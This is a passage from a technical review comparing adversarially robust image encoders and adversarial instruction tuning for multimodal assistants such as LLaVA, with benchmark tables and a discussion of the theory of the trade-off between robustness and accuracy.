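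They tested the savings on a mid-sized encoder, ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone. With 224-by-224-pixel images throughout, it reached 75.5% accuracy on clean images and 54.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Shrinking the images to 112 by 112 for the first stage cut that stage's computation to a quarter, and the scores fell only to 73.0% and 52.5%. Hiding a random three quarters of the patches saves as much computation but gave 67.3% and 46.5%. They suggest that shrinking works better because it loses the least information. Using weak attacks in the first stage did not reduce robustness, as one, two and three PGD steps all led to about 52.5% under attack. Without the finishing stage, the 112-pixel model scored only 39.3% under attack.

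Web pictures come with captions instead of category labels, so AdvXL uses a frozen text encoder from an existing CLIP-style model to turn each caption into a target vector. The image encoder learns to match each attacked picture to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. The pictures come from DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs filtered from 12.8 billion candidates.

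AdvXL was built to classify ImageNet, so its training ends with an adversarial stage on ImageNet itself. The code repository for the paper, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), lists 5.12 billion training samples at 84 by 84 pixels, 38.4 million at 224 (30 passes through ImageNet) and 6.4 million at 336 (5 passes). The largest model, with about a billion parameters, correctly classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter 11.4 points above the previous record.

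Two related encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, are trained only on web-scale images and captions, without the ImageNet stage. They are less specialized for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which matters a great deal in an assistant.

### ΔCLIP step by step

ΔCLIP uses the same basic idea as AdvXL but aims at a general replacement for CLIP. Its loss is CLIP's own contrastive loss, applied to attacked images. For a batch of n images x_i with captions t_i, image encoder φ and text encoder ψ, training solves

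$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|z_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z_k),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for an attacked image, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for a caption. The learned number τ scales the similarities, as the multiplier in CLIP does. The attacker alters the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them to the right ones.

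TeCoA's loss has the same form as the first fraction, but it always compares the image with the same 1,000 class names. This loss compares the image with the captions in the batch. If one caption is "a terrier asleep on a red sofa" and another is "a terrier asleep on a lawn", the encoder must robustly encode the setting as well as the breed. Unlike FARE's loss, this one has no term for the original CLIP's embeddings.

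Wang, Xie and colleagues made four further choices:

1. They trained the text encoder first, on clean data with the same schedule, and froze it during the adversarial training. Only the image encoder learns to resist attacks, and its targets stay fixed while it does so.
2. They trained on DataComp-1B with two kinds of caption in equal parts. Half are the original texts from the web, and half are machine-written captions from a recaptioned version of the dataset, which they added for richer language supervision.
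3. They added the captioning loss from CoCa, an earlier image-text model. It requires the model to generate the caption word by word from the image, where the contrastive loss only requires it to tell one caption from another. In early experiments, this raised both clean and robust performance.
4. They split the training into three stages of increasing image size and attack strength.

The captioning loss may matter especially for assistants because CoCa's text decoder, like LLaVA, uses the encoder's outputs for the whole picture, whereas FARE's loss constrains only the class token. Wang, Xie and colleagues do not give this as their reason, and they report the benefit only in passing.

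The table lists the three stages, with a rough estimate of each stage's share of the computation in the last column. The estimate assumes that the work per image is proportional to the number of patches and the number of gradient computations.

| Stage | Image size | Patches | Attack steps | Budget | Training samples | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112×112 | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
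| 2 | 224×224 | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336×336 | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The final size matches LLaVA-1.5's input size. By the same estimate, training on all 5.76 billion samples with the third-stage settings would have taken about nine times as much computation.

### The compute bill

Training the final encoder, a ViT-H/14, took about four days on a TPU v4-512 pod, which has 512 of Google's accelerator cores. That is about 49,000 core-hours. The text encoder needed its own clean training run, and it is unclear whether the four days include it.

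ΔCLIP's three training stages take about 18 billion gradient computations, roughly 640 times FARE's 28 million and 1.4 times the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training. About 85% of ΔCLIP's are on images of 112 by 112 pixels, so the total is less demanding than it looks.

Only one group has to do this pretraining if it releases the weights, as Wang, Li and colleagues did for AdvXL. Everyone who uses the encoder still has to rebuild the assistant, though this takes little compute compared with the pretraining. LLaVA's existing projector cannot process ΔCLIP's vectors, because they have a different length and ΔCLIP was not trained to imitate CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their models can serve as "drop-in replacements" for CLIP and LLaVA in many cases.

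### Testing an encoder before building the assistant

In 2025, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues devised a test that avoids rebuilding an assistant for every candidate encoder, and Malik, Naseer and Khan extended it in 2026. The test checks whether a simple map can carry a robust encoder's features into CLIP's embedding space, where they can be used with CLIP's text encoder.

The procedure freezes both the robust encoder φ_r and the original CLIP encoder φ_c and trains only a linear map W on ImageNet pictures. In the 2026 version, the loss is

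$$L_{\mathrm{align}}(W)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big),$$

where B is the number of images in a batch. The 2025 version minimizes the squared distance between the two vectors, and the appendix to the 2026 study still gives that form. Training lasts six epochs. The mapped features then do zero-shot classification with CLIP's sentence embeddings, while a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 tries to lower their similarity to the correct sentence.

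A linear map can rotate, stretch and combine features, but it cannot restore information the encoder has discarded. If the mapped features still separate images into categories the encoder never trained on, the encoder must have kept the information needed to distinguish those categories in a form that is easy to extract. This suggests that LLaVA's projector, a slightly more flexible network, could use it too.

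In the 2025 results, the two AdvXL encoders kept 40% to 85% of their predictions correct under attack, depending on the dataset. The encoders whose adversarial training used only ImageNet fell below 60% on every dataset. The 2026 study added two more ImageNet-only models and found the same pattern.

The test correctly ranked the encoders that Malik, Naseer and Khan then built into LLaVA, but only three encoders, two AdvXL and one ImageNet-only, went through both the test and the full training. The AdvXLCLIP encoders, which did best in the assistant, do not appear in the published test results. The test also measures accuracy under attack and uses one vector per image, so it gives little evidence about the performance lost on clean images or about the several hundred patch vectors that LLaVA receives.

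### What the encoders did inside LLaVA

For the full comparison, Malik, Naseer and Khan used LLaVA-1.5's two training stages and tested on 500 images per dataset. The table's caption score is the average CIDEr on two datasets, and its question score is the average accuracy on four. The attack is the staged APGD-Ensemble at 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Questions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, attacked |
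|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 100.3 | 54.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| FARE⁴ | ImageNet | 87.6 | 48.5 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | web, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 44.6 | 32.9 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | web, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web | 96.1 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 25.9 |

The AdvXL encoders are much more robust than FARE⁴ but do slightly worse on clean images, so web-scale training by itself did not remove the loss in clean performance. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is smaller than either AdvXL encoder, recovers most of that loss and is also more robust. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H averages 100.0 on clean captions, within half a point of the original CLIP.

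AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H have the same architecture, and Malik, Naseer and Khan describe AdvXLCLIP-H as the pretrained-only variant. The gap of about 17 points between them on clean captions is the best evidence that training on ImageNet makes an encoder worse for use in an assistant. It supports the overfitting hypothesis more directly than the comparison by Wang, Xie and colleagues does. But it doesn't prove that FARE does similar damage, because the final AdvXL stage trains a classifier, while FARE is designed to preserve the original encoder's embeddings.

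Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that multimodal pretraining (training on images together with text) is the critical factor, and that scale without text is insufficient. Their evidence for the second claim is weak. The encoder they cite, the ViT-B/16, was trained without text, but also on only ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and it is much smaller than the other encoders. A fair test would need an encoder adversarially trained on a billion images without captions, and their comparison doesn't include one.

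They also find that AdPO, which improves on FARE⁴, is similarly limited under the ensemble attack, and they attribute this to its closeness to CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as the FARE encoder but scores 28.5 points higher on captioning under attack, so model size does not explain the difference. The two encoders differ both in their training data and in whether they are tied to CLIP's embeddings, and either could be responsible.

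The earlier *Robust-LLaVA* tested only encoders that had gone through the ImageNet stage, and its clean results were correspondingly worse. The better AdvXL assistant averaged 66.6 on clean images across two captioning datasets and one question-answering dataset, against 72.9 for FARE⁴ and 85.5 for the original CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* is generous in describing this as "comparable clean performance".

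Its results on natural image corruptions are more favourable. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues applied 15 corruptions, such as snow, blur and noise, and measured how much the caption score fell from the mildest version of each to the most severe. The average fall was about 24% with the original CLIP, 34% with AdvXL-G and 52% with FARE⁴. The smaller fall with AdvXL-G than with FARE⁴ fits the claim that varied data makes an encoder generalize better, although the fall was still smallest with the original CLIP.

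They also tried to avoid the loss of clean performance by giving LLaVA two encoders, CLIP for detail and AdvXL-G for robustness, each with its own projector. The clean average returned to 85.5, the same as with CLIP alone. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, however, the COCO caption score was 18.1, against 93.2 with AdvXL-G alone. An attacker can mislead the language model by corrupting only CLIP's vectors, so the assistant was almost as fragile as with CLIP alone.

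### Training the assistant on attacked pictures

Even a robust encoder lets some of an attack through. Adversarial instruction tuning trains the rest of the assistant to cope with what remains. During LLaVA's second training stage, an attacker perturbs each image to make the correct answer less likely, and the assistant learns to give that answer anyway. For an image x, a request p and an answer made of tokens y_1 to y_T, the objective is

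$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,z,\,p\big).$$

P_θ is the probability the assistant assigns to each token given the previous ones. FARE's attacker targets only the encoder's output, but this attacker computes its gradient through the language model, the projector and the encoder, as a real attacker with access to the whole assistant would.

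Both teams reduced the computation needed for training by using LoRA, which trains small added matrices inside the language model instead of all its weights. Wang, Xie and colleagues, who believe they were the first to propose this kind of training, trained one version with three attack steps at 4/255 and another with five at 8/255. The second version took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 graphics processors.

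The method fails on an assistant with the standard CLIP encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that their attempt produced "a completely crashed model". Malik, Naseer and Khan found that the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the average question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while the scores under the ensemble attack were still zero.

A likely reason is that an attack on standard CLIP changes the visual tokens so much that they no longer show what is in the picture. The language model then has to produce the right answer from misleading input, and it can lower its loss by relying less on the picture. The drops in score fit this explanation. Scores fell by 45% on captions, which can't be guessed from a request to describe a picture, and by 33% on questions, whose answers can sometimes be guessed from the wording.

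The training works with AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder. The table compares the assistant before and after training, again using averages from Malik, Naseer and Khan.

| Test condition | Captions, before | Captions, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.1 | 92.1 | 51.9 | 49.4 |
| Single APGD run, 8/255 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 25.9 | 30.2 |

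Malik, Naseer and Khan call the loss on clean images minimal. The trade-off looks reasonable for questions, where the assistant loses 2.5 points on clean images and gains 4.3 under the strongest attack. It is less attractive for captions, where the assistant loses 4.0 points on clean images and gains 1.9 under attack, and a gain that small on 500 images per dataset could be partly chance.

The results for ΔCLIP follow the same pattern. The next table shows average results on the two caption datasets and the two question datasets that Wang, Xie and colleagues used. ΔLLaVA uses the ΔCLIP encoder with ordinary instruction tuning, and the Δ²LLaVA models use adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 or 8/255.

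| Assistant | Captions, clean | Questions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 100.3 | 54.3 | 1.9 | 0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 100.1 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 29.4 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 97.3 | 58.6 | 63.5 | 31.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 87.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 | 37.5 |

ΔLLaVA is the strongest support for the view that robust pretraining removes the loss in performance. On clean images it equals the ordinary assistant on captions and beats it on questions, though its encoder is larger than the CLIP encoder it is compared with and takes in larger images. Adversarial tuning at 8/255 then lowers clean caption scores by almost 13 points and raises caption scores under attack by less than 3. On questions, it lowers clean scores by about 5 points and raises scores under attack by about 8. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute such losses to the known trade-off between clean performance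 and robustness, which implies that their pretraining has not eliminated it.

The extra training is more useful against an attacker who wants one exact output and has a larger budget. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make each model output six target sentences, with ten images per sentence, at 16/255, a budget at which the changes become easier to see. The attack succeeded in 65% of cases against FARE⁴, 20% against Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 3.3% against Δ²LLaVA⁸. Some of the perturbed images for the Δ²LLaVA models contained partly legible pieces of the target sentence.

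### Whether to keep the encoder frozen

The two teams disagree about which parts of the assistant adversarial instruction tuning should change. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained the encoder during the adversarial stage, at one twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the assistant. Malik, Naseer and Khan normally froze the encoder and trained only the projector and the language model.

When they also updated the encoder, the caption score under the ensemble attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 that the assistant had reached with no adversarial tuning. Clean scores rose slightly. They conclude that the tuning must preserve the robust features from pretraining. Instruction tuning uses far fewer images than the web-scale pretraining did, so this may be another case of brief training on a small dataset undoing part of what an encoder learned from a large one.

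Extending adversarial training to the first stage helped little. With the encoder frozen, it lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 42.0 and raised question accuracy from 30.2% to 30.7%. Using five attack steps instead of three during tuning didn't help either.

Wang, Xie and colleagues still gained robustness while updating their encoder, perhaps because they used a low learning rate or because their strongest version trained with a larger budget. They did not report a version with the encoder frozen, so freezing it might have made their assistant even more robust.

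## The view that some cost is unavoidable

Wang, Xie and colleagues blamed their assistant's losses on clean inputs on a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The theoretical case for this trade-off predates CLIP. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate on clean inputs, however much data it learns from.

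### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each input in their problem belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability and consists of d + 1 numbers, or features. The label is y, and the features are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

With p = 0.95, the feature x₁ matches the label 95% of the time. The other d features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

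Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can hardly affect the reliable feature, whose value is always +1 or −1. The change is also small compared with the natural variation of any weak feature. But if the attacker shifts all the weak features against the label, their mean moves from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and averaging them gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. In a photograph, the weak features might be faint regularities of texture spread over thousands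 of pixels.

### The theorem in numbers

Theorem 2.1 covers every possible classifier for this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
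|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

The bound can be derived by counting 10,000 inputs. In 500 of them the reliable feature is wrong, while the weak features are still centred on the correct side. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it gets at least 400 of these 500 right. It must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they conflict with the reliable one. The attacker then reverses the weak features, so they conflict with the reliable feature in the 9,500 inputs where it is right. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 1,900 of these inputs right, which is 19% of the total. In the other 500 inputs all the features now point the wrong way, and a classifier whose 100 mistakes before the attack were all on conflicting inputs gets none of them right.

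A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without an attack, so the bound is tight. Robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points here, and more data would not reduce the loss, because the most accurate classifier possible is vulnerable to attack. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, with slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same classifier gives clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

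They were cautious about how far this carries over to real images, but they found a similar pattern in experiments. On small training sets, especially of MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, much as extra training data would. On the full datasets it lowered clean accuracy, and the loss grew with the strength of the attack. This is some evidence that scale alone won't remove the loss, although their largest dataset was only a subset of ImageNet.

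### Whether photographs resemble the toy problem

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes do not overlap the way the toy classes do. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance between training images, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

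| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All four distances are more than twice the budget, so an attacked image of one class cannot be identical to an attacked image of another. For SVHN this holds only after dropping three of the 73,257 images, and Restricted ImageNet also has a handful of duplicates and noisy pictures. The ImageNet budget in the table is smaller than the 4/255 (0.016) common in work on assistants, but the classes are far enough apart for the larger budget too.

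Yang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. The classifier assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest image. If an attacker moves a dog picture by less than r, the picture is still within r of the dogs and more than r from every other class, so its label cannot change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their theorem does not apply to the toy problem, whose two classes overlap because bell curves have no outer limit.

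The measurements support this conclusion less well than the theorem does. The theorem requires separation between all the images that could ever occur, but Yang and colleagues measured finite datasets, a gap they acknowledge. A finite dataset can be separated even when the trade-off is unavoidable. For example, a finite sample from the toy problem would pass their test, because with 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes typically differ by about 5.5 in at least one feature, roughly 90 times the attacker's 0.06. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference, so almost any two photographs are far apart by this measure, including two of the same dog.

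Even when a robust classifier exists, the available examples may not be enough to learn one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) contains a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of problems in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. A perfectly robust classifier exists for every problem in the family, and a simple algorithm learns a perfectly accurate classifier from examples, but those examples are not enough to learn a robust one.

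Human vision is the usual evidence that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues accept that such classifiers may exist, but note that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust model could match human vision and still score lower on those benchmarks than a less robust model.

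### How much data robust learning needs

Yang and colleagues blame the observed trade-off on training methods that generalize poorly, producing models that do much better on training images than on new ones. On SVHN they added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a robust training method. Clean accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. The best clean accuracy from ordinary training was 96.7%, so dropout recovered most of the clean accuracy lost in robust training.

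Poor generalization is also what one would expect from too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of inputs scattered around opposite centres in a space of d dimensions. They set the scatter so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean inputs. To reach 1% error under attack, a simple averaging method needs a number of examples n proportional to

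$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

With fewer than about that number divided by log d, no learning method of any kind does much better than guessing.

A classifier learned from few examples has noisy weights. On a clean input the errors largely cancel, because some push the answer one way and some the other. An attacker can shift every feature in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so that the errors add up. More examples reduce the noise, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

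The formula implies that doubling the budget quadruples the data needed, and that larger images need more. For a 336×336 colour image, √d is about 580. This figure doesn't predict how much data photographs need, because their structure is quite different. Even in theory, the requirement varies with the data. Schmidt and colleagues show that when features are nearly all-or-nothing, like MNIST's black and white pixels, a rounding step removes the need for extra examples.

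This result favours the pretraining view. FARE was trained on 1.28 million different images, and ΔCLIP on a collection about a thousand times larger. In the Schmidt model, enough data removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but in the Tsipras model the trade-off remains even with infinite data. The ΔCLIP assistant matched the ordinary LLaVA on clean captions and kept about 60% of its caption score under attack at 8/255. This suggests that the trade-off is much weaker in captioning photographs than in the Tsipras model, where a classifier that gives up no clean accuracy has almost no robustness.

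### Clean scores as the training budget grows

The practical evidence for a trade-off comes from training the same model with different perturbation budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues treat the budget as a way to choose between clean and robust performance. The table gives average scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets for LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B. The attacked scores are for attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

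| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |
| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |

Replacing CLIP with FARE² lowers LLaVA's score on clean images by 5.1 points and raises its score under attack by 19.1. Moving from FARE² to FARE⁴ lowers the clean score by another 6.1 points and raises the score under attack by only 6.2. This second step is even less favorable in OpenFlamingo, which loses 3.9 points on clean images and gains 2.4 under attack. Under a weaker attack at 2/255, OpenFlamingo scores lower with FARE⁴ than with FARE² (18.4 against 19.7). Training at the larger budget of 4/255 is still useful, because Schlarmann and colleagues found that only the encoders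 trained at that budget fully resisted targeted attacks with imperceptible changes.

Web-scale pretraining doesn't remove this pattern. When Wang, Xie and colleagues instruction-tuned their ΔCLIP-based assistant on images attacked at 8/255 instead of 4/255, its score on clean COCO images fell from 116.6 to 108.6.

If the weak features in the toy problem varied in strength, one would expect a steady decline, because a larger budget lets the attacker reverse more of them and robust training then has to give up more of them. But the decline would look the same if robust training were just inefficient and needed more data, a larger network or a better loss as the budget grows. Each of these comparisons changes only the budget, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

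The table also contains evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean performance and robustness. FARE⁴ beats TeCoA² on both clean and attacked images in both assistants, though the two encoders have the same architecture and were trained on the same images. The better training objective improved both scores, and nobody has shown that FARE's objective can't be improved on in the same way. Tuning the ΔCLIP assistant at the larger budget lowered its clean performance but did not improve its robustness on every measure, since its average caption score under attack at 8/255 was no higher.

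Experiments like these can show that a cost is avoidable, but failing to avoid it doesn't prove that nothing could. Proving that a cost is unavoidable for photographs would require showing that part of the standard encoder's performance depends on features that perturbations of up to 4/255 can reverse, and that no more robust features in the same pictures could replace them. None of these studies shows this. The theorem also covers only classification into two classes, and nobody has extended it to captions or open-ended answers.

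### Adding noise at inference

Some responses to the trade-off keep the standard encoder. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image just before the assistant processed it, which requires no training. They report that this raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable to those of robust models and largely preserved its performance on clean images.

Their explanation is that attacked images are fragile. The attack has to push the encoder's features far from those of the clean image by changing the pixels only slightly, and random noise disturbs this finely tuned change more than it disturbs an ordinary picture. In their measurements, noise raised the similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71 with the standard encoder, but barely changed the similarity of 0.95 with the adversarially tuned assistant.

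Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the noise and optimizes the perturbation over several noisy copies of the image at once. The defence still helped, but it did not withstand fully adaptive attackers, who know the whole defence and design the attack around it. They therefore recommend adding noise only where the attacker does not know how the image is processed at inference.

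The toy problem shows why adding noise does not reliably stop attacks. If we add noise as large as the weak features' own variation, the averaging classifier's clean accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98.3%, and the attacker's shift still produces the wrong answer 98.3% of the time. The attack still works because random noise cancels out over 10,000 features and a consistent shift does not. Noise can therefore disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

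Changing the prompt text helped less. Malik and colleagues tried warning the assistant that the image might be manipulated, and adding random strings or sentences. With the standard encoder, these changes brought only marginal gains against their stronger attack.

### Pairing a standard encoder with a robust one

The 2025 attempt to combine CLIP with AdvXL-G in one assistant failed under attack, and Malik and colleagues tried more combinations in their June 2026 study. The table gives averages over two groups of three datasets, on clean images and under a single APGD run at 4/255. The first group is COCO, Flickr30k and TextVQA, and the second is three sets of questions about photographs.

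| Encoders | First group, clean | First group, attacked | Second group, clean | Second group, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.5 | 10.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| AdvXL-G | 66.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 41.3 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 85.5 | 12.7 | 57.8 | 17.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 73.5 | 37.4 | 54.7 | 32.2 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE⁴ | 74.5 | 39.9 | 53.9 | 32.1 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 65.4 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 41.7 |

On the second group, AdvXL-G paired with CLIP does slightly worse under attack than CLIP alone. AdvXL-G paired with FARE⁴ scores about the same as FARE⁴ alone. Under the stronger staged attack at 4/255, that pair averages 23.4 on the first group, while AdvXL-G alone averages 43.3. Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder limits the whole assistant.

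The Tsipras argument explains this result well. During instruction tuning on clean images, the language model learns to use whatever best predicts the right answer, and CLIP's vectors carry more detail than AdvXL-G's. CLIP's vectors then act like the weak features in that argument, because they predict answers better on clean images but an attacker can reverse them. The robust vectors are still in the input, but this training doesn't teach the language model to favor them when the two disagree.

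Tuning a paired assistant on attacked images would give it that reason, but Malik and colleagues report no such experiment. In the toy problem, adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features and lose the extra clean accuracy they provided. An assistant that learned to use CLIP's vectors only when the robust encoder's vectors supported them might keep some of the detail, though an attacker could then target details too fine for the robust encoder to capture.

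## What is lost in zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification uses only the image encoder and a text encoder, so its scores show the effect of robust training on the encoder without the influence of a projector or language model. The three views lead to different predictions. If careful fine-tuning is enough, FARE should lose little accuracy. If web-scale training removes the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, ΔCLIP should lose none. If part of the tradeoff is unavoidable, some loss should remain however the encoder is trained.

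### ImageNet and 13 other datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original CLIP and four robust versions on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, including images of everyday objects, car models, satellite views and tissue slides. They attacked the images with two versions of APGD, each run for 100 iterations. One raises the ordinary classification loss, and the other pushes the image towards particular wrong categories. Mao and colleagues had used a weaker, untargeted attack when they introduced TeCoA.

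The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns are averages over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE² | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
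| FARE⁴ | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE² loses 6.1 points of accuracy on clean images from the other datasets, but it classifies 43.1% of images correctly under attack at 2/255, where CLIP classifies none correctly. FARE⁴, which is trained with twice the perturbation budget, loses another 5.9 points on clean images. It gains only 2.8 points over FARE² at 2/255 but 11.9 at 4/255, so the further loss in clean accuracy is worthwhile only against the stronger attack.

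TeCoA² loses about twice as much clean accuracy as FARE² and is no more robust at 2/255, but it leads by 6.5 points at 4/255. FARE⁴'s half-point lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 comes entirely from PCAM, the tissue-slide dataset. Without it, the two encoders average 31.0% and 30.9%.

### Where the losses fall

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table gives clean accuracy on each dataset, with FARE⁴'s accuracy under attack at 4/255 in the last column.

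| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ | FARE⁴, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 78.4 | 84.7 | 64.1 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 93.4 | 96.0 | 74.4 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 93.2 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 76.1 | 87.1 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) | 87.9 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 40.6 |
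| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 95.2 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 77.7 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 71.1 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 43.8 | 17.3 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 58.1 | 12.5 |
| Stanford Cars (models) | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| FGVC (aircraft variants) | 31.8 | 14.0 | 26.7 | 11.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 |
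| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 52.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |

On everyday objects, both FARE encoders slightly beat CLIP. The losses are largest on satellite images and on fine distinctions within one kind of object, such as cars or flowers. On EuroSAT, a satellite dataset with ten categories, FARE⁴'s 18.3% accuracy is not far above chance. EuroSAT also accounts for nearly half of FARE²'s total loss, and without it FARE² trails CLIP by an average of only 3.3 points. On PCAM, which has two categories, CLIP itself does little better than chance, so a loss can't be measured there.

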